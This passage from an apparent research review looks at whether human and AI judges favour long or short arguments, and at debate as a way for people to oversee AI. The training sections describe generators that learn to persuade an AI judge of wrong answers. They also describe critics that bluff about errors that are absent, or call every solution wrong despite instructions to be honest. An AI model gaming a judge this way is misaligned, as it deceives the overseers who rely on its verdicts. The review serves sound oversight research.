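Detailed arguments from an AI can change people's minds even about conspiracy theories, where people are famously stubborn. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo replied over three rounds with counterarguments tailored to that evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 99.2% of them true.

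This fits poorly with a strong reading of Brandolini's law. Refuting a conspiracy theory takes far more words than stating one, but these participants read the long refutations. However, they had agreed to take part, and the AI addressed their own reasons for believing the theory. An evaluator on the thirtieth comparison of the day may be much less patient. Costello and colleagues also did not test whether a single dismissive sentence would have worked as well.

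Persuasive detail isn't always accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. The most effective instruction was to pack the conversation with facts and information, which made the models 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade did. In general, models were more persuasive when they made more checkable factual claims. But the methods that raised persuasion tended to lower accuracy. In one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to be informative.

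An AI system under these instructions behaves rather like a Gish galloper. Political opinions aren't right or wrong the way an answer about melting ice is, so the result may not carry over to factual disputes. If it does, a good explanation may lose to a longer text full of dubious facts.

Han, Ma and colleagues, in *Beyond Detection* (2026), tested how people respond to a wrong AI argument shown next to a correct human one. Their AI system stages a debate about a news claim, looks up evidence and gives a verdict. In one part of the study, 100 people judged claims that the system had got wrong. Some saw its verdict with the full debate, some saw a correct article by professional fact-checkers at Snopes, some saw both and the rest saw neither.

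| What participants saw | Correct on false claims | Correct on true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.6% | 68.8% |
| The wrong AI verdict and debate | 42.0% | 52.0% |
| The correct article | 81.2% | 82.8% |
| Both | 68.0% | 75.6% |

The wrong AI material wiped out more than half of the benefit of the correct article, even though participants knew that some explanations might come from AI and be unreliable, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. People who saw both the article and the AI material still did better than people who saw neither. Each group had only 25 members. The wrong material was also long and full of evidence, so a one-line verdict might have done more or less damage.

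### Twenty-four people and fifteen explanations

One experiment compares wrong explanations of different lengths. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge AI explanations of 15 questions adapted from the Watson–Glaser test of critical thinking. A typical question is whether a statement makes a certain assumption. GPT-5 wrote explanations of 42 to 150 words, each ending in a yes or no. In seven of them, the researchers put an error in the conclusion but left the reasoning before it unchanged.

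Friedman and colleagues then estimated how likely a participant was to judge each kind of explanation correctly, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| AI explanation | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Correct | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

When the explanation was wrong, participants did worse than a coin toss if it was short or long, and about as well as a coin toss if it was of medium length. Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium length may be a "sweet spot", with enough structure to engage readers without overwhelming them.

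This is weak evidence because the sample is small and the intervals are wide. The researchers also sorted the explanations into thirds by length after GPT-5 had written them, rather than setting the lengths in advance. The seven wrong explanations average just over two per length group, so one medium-length explanation with an unusually obvious error could account for much of the pattern. The statistical model allowed for some questions being harder than others, but apparently not for some people being better judges than others, so the intervals may be too narrow.

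The planted errors were also unusual in that they left the reasoning intact, so a careful reader only had to notice that the conclusion didn't follow from it. Some participants did, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Wrong explanations in real life usually go wrong earlier, and their conclusions match their reasoning. In a dispute, an opponent can also point out the switch, but no one did that for these participants.

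Taken at face value, the results are unfavorable to both the shortest and the longest texts. The ice cube explanation, at 74 words, is close to the median length of 70, but the 15-word dismissal is far shorter than anything Friedman and colleagues tested. Their shortest text was 42 words, so we don't know how readers would judge one of 15. If short wrong texts really are harder to see through, it might be harder still, or it might look so thin that readers become suspicious.

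### Predictions for the ice cube

An evaluator may read the explanation of the ice cube and then the dismissal, have two minutes to choose, and never learn the answer. Sah and colleagues' results suggest that confidence will strongly influence the choice under these conditions, but here both sides sound sure. The explanation gives reasons and the dismissal gives almost none, which should favour the explanation if people treat the dispute as they treat corrections. The explanation's length may also help, since longer explanations made readers more confident in AI answers whether or not the answers were right.

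A few changes could reverse this prediction. Suppose the explainer writes "I think the level stays the same, though cooling might have a slight effect". This is more careful than the original and no less correct, but the dismissal now sounds more confident than the explanation. An evaluator who can't work out the physics has a reason to trust the dismissal and may be less inclined to check it.

Making the explanation 20 steps long could have the same result. Most of the evidence that detail persuades people comes from texts an ordinary reader can follow, and people may react differently when they can't follow the explanation.

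The critic's reputation should matter too. If the evaluator judges the same critic every day and regularly learns who was right, confident mistakes will damage the critic's credibility. In the witness experiments, a single mistake was enough to reverse people's preference. Critics have this reason to be careful only if their mistakes come to light.

The research on corrections is also limited because the correct text comes second, as a reply to the false one, whereas in the ice cube dispute the false text is the reply. A reader who has just accepted the correct explanation may resist the dismissal or take it as the final verdict. Experimenters could test which happens by swapping the order of the texts.

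Detecting a small preference for the dismissal would require many more judgements than most of these studies collected. An experimenter needs about 780 independent choices to have an 80% chance of detecting that people choose the dismissal 55% of the time instead of 50%. If people choose it 60% of the time, about 190 are enough. Friedman and colleagues had 168 judgements of wrong explanations, split among three lengths and made by only 24 people.

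## What human judges do when both sides argue

Few of the psychology experiments let two sides answer each other, and an opponent's reply might cancel the effects of length and confidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 369 people, who each read one debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty.

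### A longer case against a suspect

The judges saw only what two AI debaters wrote about the story, not the story itself. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each gave an account of the facts, then an argument, then a rebuttal. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side's argument and rebuttal used one of four tricks: repeatedly returning to an opening claim, relying on a logical fallacy, stating plain facts in jargon, or arguing at greater length. The tricks supported the true accusation as often as the false one.

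Judges chose the side with the trick 58.6% of the time, 8.6 points more than the roughly 50% expected if the tricks had no effect (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2 points).

Added length had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points. The 72 judges who saw a lengthened case chose it about 61% of the time. The interval runs from −0.8 to 22.3 points, so the real effect could be zero or twice the estimate. Chance could also explain the differences between the effects of the four tricks.

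The longer side's extra sentences gave a second reason for its accusation, with facts to support it. They lengthened its argument from three sentences to five and its rebuttal from five to seven. A judge who prefers two reasons to one isn't necessarily biased, because the second may be good evidence. The difference in length, twelve sentences against eight, was also much smaller than in the ice cube dispute, where the explanation is five times as long as the dismissal.

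Liu and colleagues tested each manipulated debate on six AI judges before showing it to people. They regenerated the debate unless at least one AI judge moved towards the side with the trick and none moved away. People therefore saw only tricks that had already worked on an AI model, and an ordinary long argument would probably affect them less.

We also don't know whether length helped false accusations as much as true ones. Liu and colleagues don't give separate figures for the two, and with about 36 judges in each group, they would mean little.

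Judges identified the culprit just over 51% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing, whether or not the debate contained a trick. Nobody judged the suspects without reading a debate, so the debates may still have helped, but they clearly did not make the culprit easy to identify.

Judges rarely noticed the tricks. When one side had argued at greater length, 35% correctly named that side as the more biased one, and 21% also picked out length as the reason. Across all four tricks, judges who correctly named the side using the trick had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. This gap doesn't establish that noticing a trick protects people from it, because judges answered the bias question after giving their verdict and may simply have called the side they voted against biased. Those who named the correct side were also no better than the others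 at identifying the culprit.

In one of the stories, a diamond necklace disappears at a party. The thief is a quiet guest whose pointed heels leave marks in the carpet, and the innocent suspect is a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets. Among judges who explained their verdict, 29 of the 34 who relied mainly on physical evidence chose the right suspect, compared with 4 of the other 16. Many of the judges who got it wrong reasoned that the colonel had somewhere to hide the necklace. Like the air escaping from the ice cube, the large pockets are real but don't settle the question. Relying on physical evidence didn't help judges in an easier story about a missing quarterback, so it isn't a general remedy.

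### Speaking first

Speaking order may have mattered more than any of the tricks. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In debates without tricks, the gap was wider, at 75% versus 32%.

The true accusation always came first in two stories and always came second in the other two, so the gap that Liu and colleagues attribute to order could also mean that the second pair of stories was harder. Among judges who explained their verdict, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first pair and 51% and 29% in the second.

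Some evidence suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. Readers of the original stories had voted on the suspects on a website called 5-Minute Mystery. They found the necklace story hard, casting almost as many votes against the colonel as against the thief. They found a story about a stolen school trophy much easier, casting 1,161 votes against the culprit and 190 against the innocent suspect used in the debate. Yet debate judges did better on the necklace story, where the true side spoke first, than on the trophy story, where it spoke second. The debates may have left out whatever made the trophy story easy, though. Swapping the speaking order within each story would show whether order made the difference.

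If speaking first is an advantage, it helps the ice cube explanation, because the dismissal comes second. It would hinder a critic who is right just as much.

The tricks may also have worked mainly for the second speaker. Judges chose the first speaker 71% of the time when neither side used a trick, 67% when the first speaker used one, and 50% when the second speaker did. Only 72 judges saw debates without tricks, so the pattern could be noise. If it is real, a critic may gain more from a longer rebuttal than an explainer does from a longer explanation.

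### One hundred words a turn

The human experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* involved 507 people and gave both sides the same word limit and no advantage from order. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued about science and technology, each writing three turns of at most 100 words. They wrote each turn at the same time, without seeing what the other was writing, and the researchers also prepared a version of every debate with the arguments swapped.

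One debate was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. One side argued, correctly, that the United States had banned these flights and so held back an existing market. The other argued that the government had only funded research and then lost interest because the idea wasn't viable. Participants chose between two such statements, read the debate, and chose again. Others took part in a consultancy, where they could question the consultant.

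| | Judges | Right before | Right after | Changed to the right answer | Changed to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

Nineteen people changed from the wrong answer to the right one after a debate, and four changed in the other direction. In consultancy, about as many people switched each way, as one would expect if people tended to believe a consultant who was wrong half the time. Consultancy also raised average confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, compared with 58 to 68 for debate.

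This is good evidence that reading a debate helped, but weaker evidence that debate is better than consultancy, because the debate group happened to start ten points lower and so had more room to improve. With groups of this size, the difference between the two groups' final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, could also be due to chance.

The experiment shows that people can move towards the true case when both the true and the false case are short. It can't show whether a short text beats a long one, because both sides had the same word limit. The ice cube explanation would fit into a single turn, but someone defending a twenty-step proof would have to choose which steps to leave out.

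A judge's existing beliefs still mattered a great deal. The researchers first asked each person a general question, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Among people who got the general question wrong, accuracy on the specific one rose from 20% to 44%, which is still worse than a coin toss. Among those who got it right, accuracy rose from 62% to 70%.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had also sorted judges by their prior beliefs, using claims about COVID-19 and climate change. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, the judges in that study gained less from debate. People may be harder to persuade about subjects they have argued over for years. But these judges also started out more accurate, so there was less for a debate to correct.

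The experiments gave different results on whether confident judges are reliable. In the supersonic-flight study, judges were right 61% of the time overall after a debate, and 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. In the detective study, judges who chose one of the top two confidence levels were right less than half the time. Discarding unsure verdicts would therefore have improved the feedback in the supersonic-flight study but not in the detective study.

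### Three judges instead of one

*Humans Correct Their Judgments* also tested majority voting by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the fact. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

Most of this improvement came from the debates. In the three experiments that supplied the judges, about 59% of individuals were right after reading a debate. If three judges are each right 59% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what the groups achieved. So voting added about four percentage points to a single judge's accuracy, but it took three judges instead of one.

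In one experiment, discussing the debate did not make people more accurate. After making a first decision, 127 people discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes and then decided again. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Six people changed to the right answer and seven changed to the wrong one.

The same research found that AI judges who were right but outnumbered sometimes gave way to the majority. In panels made up of copies of one model, outnumbered judges who started out right changed their answer 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who started out wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. The human discussions showed no sign that people who were right gave in more easily than people who were wrong.

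### Quotes from a hidden story

Earlier experiments were less encouraging. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. Professional writers read a story and argued for either the right or a wrong answer to a question about it, in up to 500 characters, and supported their argument with short quotes. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose between the two answers.

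Quotes improved the workers' accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. On about half of the questions, those whose wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers, the workers were right 68.0% of the time with only the story, 73.3% with quotes added, and 71.7% with quotes and arguments. Of the 91 workers who answered a survey, 21 said they ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading.

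Giving people more time to read the arguments didn't help much either. In a pilot, Parrish and colleagues allowed 60, 90 or 120 seconds, and the limit made almost no difference to people who had arguments to read. Attention may still matter, since even two minutes is far less than the 20 or so it takes to read the story. But an extra minute is enough to read another argument, and reading the arguments more carefully doesn't seem to have helped people decide which one to trust.

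This experiment also provides some of the most direct evidence on length. For every ten extra words in an argument, workers chose its answer about 1.2 percentage points more often. That figure accounts for how often people chose the same answer without seeing any arguments, so the effect isn't just due to writers having more to say for plausible answers. True and false arguments were about equally long, so a preference for length gave neither side a systematic advantage.

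The ice cube explanation is 59 words longer than the dismissal. At 1.2 points per ten words, it would win about 57% of the time against an otherwise equally convincing dismissal. In the earlier formula, that corresponds to a λ of about 0.18, a weak preference for the longer text. However, the writers chose their own lengths, so the longer arguments may also have been better. Probably few of the writers tried to make a case in 15 words.

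A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), had writers rebut each of the original arguments. Judges decided once before and once after reading the rebuttals. The judges, who were the more accurate half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes for each decision. They were right 74.8% of the time with quotes alone, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. None of these differences was statistically significant.

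One question was what mainly concerned an alien spaceship carrying human captives. The right answer was delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The rebuttal of the wrong answer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which is short, true and easy to check. The rebuttal of the right answer called the argument for it deceptive for not showing the masters' bad intentions. Whether the masters have bad intentions is a matter of interpretation, so a judge can't settle it by searching the story for a word.

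People who had read the stories rated a sample of the rebuttals for quality. Rebuttals for the true side averaged 7.9 out of 10 and those for the false side 7.1, so the true side's were slightly better, but this didn't help it. Several judges said they had chosen the answer with the more detailed case. Writers defending a wrong answer also had good reason to mislead, because they earned 75 cents when a judge chose that answer or abstained and 20 cents when a judge chose the right one.

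Parrish and colleagues also varied how much they paid judges for admitting uncertainty. When the payments favored abstaining unless judges were at least 75% sure, those who had read the arguments and rebuttals gave wrong answers 13% of the time instead of 21%, and right answers 65% of the time instead of 72%. An evaluator who can say "I can't tell" rewards fewer bad dismissals but also fewer good explanations.

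Bowman (2022), in *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, called the first of these null results a "very slight" reason to think that debate is hard to use in practice. People who can read the whole story without a time limit answer about 90% of such questions correctly, so the questions have answers that people can find. In the discussion below the post, Christiano strongly suspected that debates with more turns could handle such questions, and thought it would be significant news if they couldn't. Barnes was more doubtful, because people often can't say why they think a text implies something. An honest debater has no single quote to offer when the evidence is a faint impression from many passages.

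Later experiments with similar stories gave much better results. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges had not read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and the quotes they revealed. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. About half of the errors in debates came from mistakes by the honest debater, while about half of those in consultancy came from the consultant hiding the relevant evidence. Greater skill would reduce the honest debater's mistakes but let the consultant hide more evidence.

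Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI debaters instead of human ones. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without help.

The later judges could not read the story themselves, so they had more to learn from the debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* suggests that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change something they already believe. The debaters could also use quotes that the judges knew were genuine. Such quotes are short and take no expertise to check, so one line from the story can defeat a long false argument.

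The ice cube dispute is somewhere in between. An evaluator who has forgotten school physics lacks the information, but probably also has a hunch about how melting ice affects the water level. Anyone can look up Archimedes' principle, but no quote proves that it applies to a bubble.

### Separating length from correctness

None of these experiments compares a one-line rebuttal with a long explanation. Liu and colleagues came closest to separating length from correctness, since they lengthened both true and false accusations. But they had too few judges to compare the two kinds, and the longer accusations always included an extra reason.

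The missing experiment would vary length, correctness and role independently, as the ice cube texts did. Each judge would choose between an opening answer and a rebuttal. Each text could be long or short, and either could be the correct one, which makes eight conditions. A simple way to describe the results is

P(judge chooses the rebuttal) = σ(a + c·C + λ ln(len_R/len_O))

len_R and len_O are the lengths of the rebuttal and the opening answer, and C is 1 if the rebuttal is right and −1 if it is wrong. The term a measures any advantage of being the rebuttal, c measures how well judges recognise the truth, and λ is the weight they give to length, as before.

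The three views about who wins lead to different predictions about these numbers. The table shows the share of judges who would choose a wrong rebuttal if the longer text is five times as long as the shorter one and a = 0. The values of c and λ are invented for illustration.

| View | Long correct explanation, short wrong rebuttal | Short correct explanation, long wrong rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Short rebuttals win (c = 0.4, λ = −0.3) | 52% | 29% |
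| The longer text wins (c = 0.4, λ = 0.3) | 29% | 52% |
| Truth wins (c = 1.4, λ = 0) | 20% | 20% |

If judges simply prefer long texts, the 29% in the first column would be easy to mistake for a preference for the truth. Testing the case in the second column would reveal the mistake.

A test would need two kinds of short rebuttal, a bare dismissal and one that gives a reason the judge can check, and two kinds of longer text, one with padding and one with a further reason. Comparing these would show whether judges respond to the number of words or to their content, which the detective debates could not show.

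In this design the rebuttal always comes second, so the results would mix the advantage of attacking with any effect of order. To separate them, the experimenter could add disputes in which each text supports its own answer without mentioning the other, and show each order to half of the judges. Every question should appear in every condition, so that a hard question can't make one condition look worse. Judges should give an answer before reading either text, as they did in the supersonic-flight study, so that the experimenter can see who changed their mind.

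Such an experiment needs many more people than the existing ones had. To have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference between rates near 50%, it would need about 610 judges in each of two groups. The same 1,220 people can serve for several comparisons, because each factor, such as the rebuttal's length or correctness, splits them in half. Testing whether length helps wrong rebuttals more than correct ones means comparing two differences, and detecting an 8-point gap between them would take about 4,900 judges.

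These numbers are also correct only if every judgement is independent. Judges who read the same pair of texts are influenced by the same quirks, such as a clumsy sentence or a tempting mistake. If n judges read each pair and their answers have correlation r, the experiment needs 1 + (n − 1)r times as many people. With 15 judges per pair and a correlation of 0.05, it needs 1.7 times as many. With only four pairs in each group and about 150 judges per pair, it would need more than eight times as many, so it is much better to write more pairs than to recruit more judges for a few.

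Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Liu and colleagues paid each participant $4.50 for about 15 minutes, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict. Excluding bonuses and the recruiting website's fees, 1,220 judges would cost about $5,500 and 4,900 judges about $22,000.

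## What happens when critics are trained to win

Researchers who train critics almost always use AI models as judges, because training takes tens of thousands of verdicts. The results therefore apply to people only indirectly. But they show what happens when a critic can try thousands of arguments and keep whatever works, which a single round of debates can't show.

Training could turn a small bias in the judge into a large advantage. In the earlier formula, the probability that a judge sides with a rebuttal is σ(a + c·C + λ ln(len_R/len_O)). Suppose, as an invented example, that c is 1, λ is 0.7, and a is set so that a 50-word critique has no advantage over the solution it attacks. If the critic then learns to write longer critiques, the verdicts change as follows.

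| Length of critique | Judge rejects a wrong solution | Judge rejects a correct solution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 150 words | 85% | 44% | 41 points |
| 1,600 words | 97% | 81% | 16 points |

If half of the solutions are correct, the critic wins 50% of the time with 50 words and 89% of the time with 1,600. With the longer critiques, the person or model writing the solutions also has much less to gain from being right.

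The critic's win rate depends heavily on λ. Parrish and colleagues' human judges seemed to have a weak preference for length (λ = 0.18), and against such a judge the 1,600-word critique would win only 62% of the time. To win nearly always, the critic would have to find other weaknesses in the judge too.

### A critic with no word limit

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a critic against an AI judge. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the rewards instead of a reward model fitted to human choices.

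A generator writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, a critic argues that the solution is wrong, and a judge decides whether the final answer is correct. A single AI model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both generator and critic. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and does not change during training. It votes eight times on each debate, and each side's reward is its share of the votes. If six votes go to the generator, the generator gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The researchers know the correct answers but use them only to measure progress.

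The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The generator started slightly below that score and soon passed it, so a weaker model was judging a stronger one for most of the training.

In preliminary runs, the critic had no length limit. Its critiques grew much longer, and it soon won on almost all problems. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's length bias. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the generator's accuracy collapsed. They also think the critic benefits from moving second, because it can adapt its attack to the solution, while the generator has to write a solution that will survive any attack.

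Training pushed the critic in these runs towards long critiques, even though it could have written "that is wrong" and stopped. A short dismissal was apparently not the best way to win with this judge. This is evidence against the view that short rebuttals have a natural advantage, but it covers only one AI judge, and neither account includes the length of the critiques or the exact win rate.

A critic that wins whatever the generator writes would explain the collapse in accuracy. Correct and wrong solutions would then earn the generator about the same reward, so training would do little to favor correct ones.

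### Limits of 50 to 150 words

Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. They stated the limit in the prompt and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. Solutions had no such limit, and the critic could still reason privately at any length before writing. The resulting game resembles the ice cube dispute, with an explanation on one side and a rebuttal of at most a few sentences on the other.

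The critic no longer won almost every time, and the generator learned more than it did without a critic.

| What decided the generator's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The AI judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The AI judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| A check against the correct answer | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between an AI judge and a perfect one. The gain of two percentage points is small and comes from only three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

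They consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic. Without one, the generator's accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, while its reward kept rising, because it was learning to persuade the judge of wrong answers. Developers need the correct answers to see where accuracy peaks and stop training there, and if they have those answers, they don't need an AI judge.

The judge's own performance followed the same pattern. Kenton and colleagues measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the verdicts always match the truth and 0 if they are unrelated to it:

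MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct solutions that it rejects. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts all 75 correct solutions and 20 of the 25 wrong ones is right 80% of the time, but its MCC is only 0.40. A judge that accepts 60 of the correct solutions and 5 of the wrong ones is also right 80% of the time, but its MCC is 0.54. MCC therefore falls when a judge starts accepting nearly everything, and also when a critic gets it to reject nearly everything.

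In the runs without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily and its written verdicts became more superficial, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500. In the runs with a critic, its MCC stayed stable for much longer and it kept working through the solution step by step.

The exact word limit seems to have mattered little, since runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words had similar peak accuracy. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the generator's accuracy held up.

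Kenton and colleagues also matched generators and critics from slightly different points in the 100-word run to see which were still improving. The critic improved over roughly the first quarter of training and the generator over the first 40%, after which neither clearly got better. So the critic's advantage did not keep growing, at least with a 100-word limit.

### What the short critiques contained

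Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end it rarely did, whichever of two prompts Kenton and colleagues gave it. Under one prompt, the critic was told to be honest and confirm correct solutions. Under the other, it was told to present the strongest evidence against every solution.

The reason is the scoring. If the critic concedes and all eight votes go to the generator, its reward is zero, while a petty objection that changes one vote earns it 0.125. Over thousands of debates, a reward like this affects the critic's behavior more than an instruction to be honest does.

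Many of the objections were still useful. The critic often pointed out steps the generator had skipped or claims it had not justified, and the judge found these objections convincing. Its complaints about ambiguous wording in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real, sometimes won a vote or two but rarely a majority. The objection about the weight of the air in the ice cube's bubble is of the same kind.

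The judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, and even a valid objection may not settle that, because a solution with a flawed step can still reach the right answer. If the critic shows that step 13 is wrong, the judge may have to solve the problem again to find out whether the answer is wrong too. Irving and colleagues designed debate to spare the judge that work.

### A weaker judge, and the right to reply

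Kenton and colleagues also trained with a weakened judge, which could not reason privately and had to give its verdict in fewer than 50 words. It probably could not solve the problems alone. With this judge, the critic mostly bluffed, confidently describing errors that the solution did not contain, and the judge was easy to sway.

In the experiments, these critiques came closest to a successful dismissal. They were short, confident and often false, and they persuaded a judge that could not check them. With the normal judge, false claims did not come to dominate, even though the length limits and the kind of critic were the same. This suggests that the danger of a short rebuttal depends less on its brevity than on whether the judge can check it.

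Letting the generator reply to the critique helped the weakened judge considerably. Its verdicts were most reliable when it read a solution, a critique and a reply, less reliable without the reply, and least reliable with the solution alone. Training with the weakened judge and a reply reached nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and no reply. Preliminary runs with the normal judge found no benefit from a reply, probably because there was less for it to correct.

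When the generator could reply to the critic, both sides became more emphatic, and the generator learned to accuse the critic of misconduct. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it did without a reply. Someone defending the ice cube explanation could likewise use a reply to point out the gap in the dismissal to the evaluator.

### Knowing the answer and getting it across

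A critic may know that a solution is wrong and still fail to convince the judge. To study this separately, Kenton and colleagues kept the solution generator fixed and trained only the critic, using the correct answers to determine its reward. The critic learned reasonably well when it was rewarded for correctly saying whether a solution was right, but it improved slowly when it was rewarded for the judge reaching the right verdict.

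They suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may change its first impression too rarely. They did not examine these critiques in detail, so it isn't clear which explanation is right. The second task also differed from the ordinary game in that the critic had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

The slow progress weakens the hope that truth is naturally easier to argue for than falsehood. The critic learned to win fairly quickly when it was rewarded for any victory, but slowly when it was rewarded only for true verdicts. The two rewards aren't directly comparable, but this pattern is what we would expect if a judge's weaknesses are easier to find than arguments that make the truth clear to it.

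It is also a reason to worry about word limits. Kenton and colleagues warn that a limit can keep the critic from explaining a subtle error at the length that would help the judge. A skipped case in a proof may take 30 words to point out, while a mistake in how two definitions interact may take 300. A 150-word limit gives the critic a reason to look for the first kind of error and ignore the second. The generator would then learn to avoid errors that are quick to explain. We can't tell from the experiment how many errors that take longer to explain would remain, because it measured only final answers.

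### Why a judge's mistakes are easy to exploit

A way of persuading a judge may work on every problem, while a mathematical technique works only on some. Kenton and colleagues found evidence for this when they trained on a fifth of the data. When the reward came from checking the answers, the generator did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised, but this gap was much smaller when the reward came from the AI judge. The generator rewarded by the judge had learned something that carried over easily to new problems, and in the runs without a critic, much of it was how to persuade the judge.

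This helps explain how a small bias becomes a large advantage. If the judge slightly favors long critiques on every problem, every practice debate trains the critic to write longer ones, while finding a real error in one solution usually teaches it little about the next.

Two simpler remedies made matters worse. In one, the judge chose between two solutions, as human evaluators do when they give pairwise preferences. The generator learned to exploit this judge faster than it exploited a judge that saw a single solution, because the choices between pairs depended on things other than correctness. In the other, the generator had to write its solution as numbered steps of limited length. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, even though such steps should be easier to check. Kenton and colleagues speculate that the formatting rules diverted effort from the mathematics. Dividing an explanation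 into steps may therefore be less useful when nobody has an incentive to find the faulty step.

It is uncertain whether the critic has to learn alongside the generator. In preliminary runs, critics that did not learn were no better than no critic. But Kenton and colleagues also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by generating many texts and selecting those that did best with the judge. In that study, adding a critic improved accuracy, but selecting the best critiques added little. Selection can only find critiques that a model already writes sometimes, so it may miss strategies that emerge during long training.

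### Better answers from a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. That generator also became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack nearly every solution harshly, flawed or not, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

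A generator can learn from a judge that is getting worse because training compares the generator's attempts at the same problem with one another. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, a correct solution still earns five times as much reward on average, even though the critic nearly always wins. The generator keeps improving as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. If that difference disappears or reverses, accuracy should stall or fall, as it did in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit.

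The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain why one judge got worse and the other remained stable.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard, with room to improve | Easier, and the model could already solve most of them |
| Models | Larger and more capable | Smaller |
| Private reasoning | Allowed at length | At most 768 tokens |
| Length of critiques | At most 50, 100 or 150 words | At most 768 tokens, or a little under 600 words |
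| Judge's verdicts over training | Stable for much longer than without a critic | Increasingly against correct solutions |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the first three differences. They think Wells and colleagues had to restrict the model's reasoning because the problems were otherwise too easy for it. If so, some of the gain in accuracy may have come from learning to do familiar mathematics within that limit. Critique length is another plausible cause, because Wells and colleagues' critic could write nearly four times as much as the least restricted critic in Kenton and colleagues' main runs. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

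How much it matters that the critic misleads the judge depends on what developers want from the training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to keep only the generator's first answer and discard the critic afterwards. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer, who has to make the strongest case regardless of the truth, and they accept that it may lie as long as the generator becomes more accurate. But they were disappointed that many of its attacks were so superficial. A developer who wants to show the critiques to human evaluators would have much more reason to object to a critic that calls every solution wrong.

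### Critics that are free to agree

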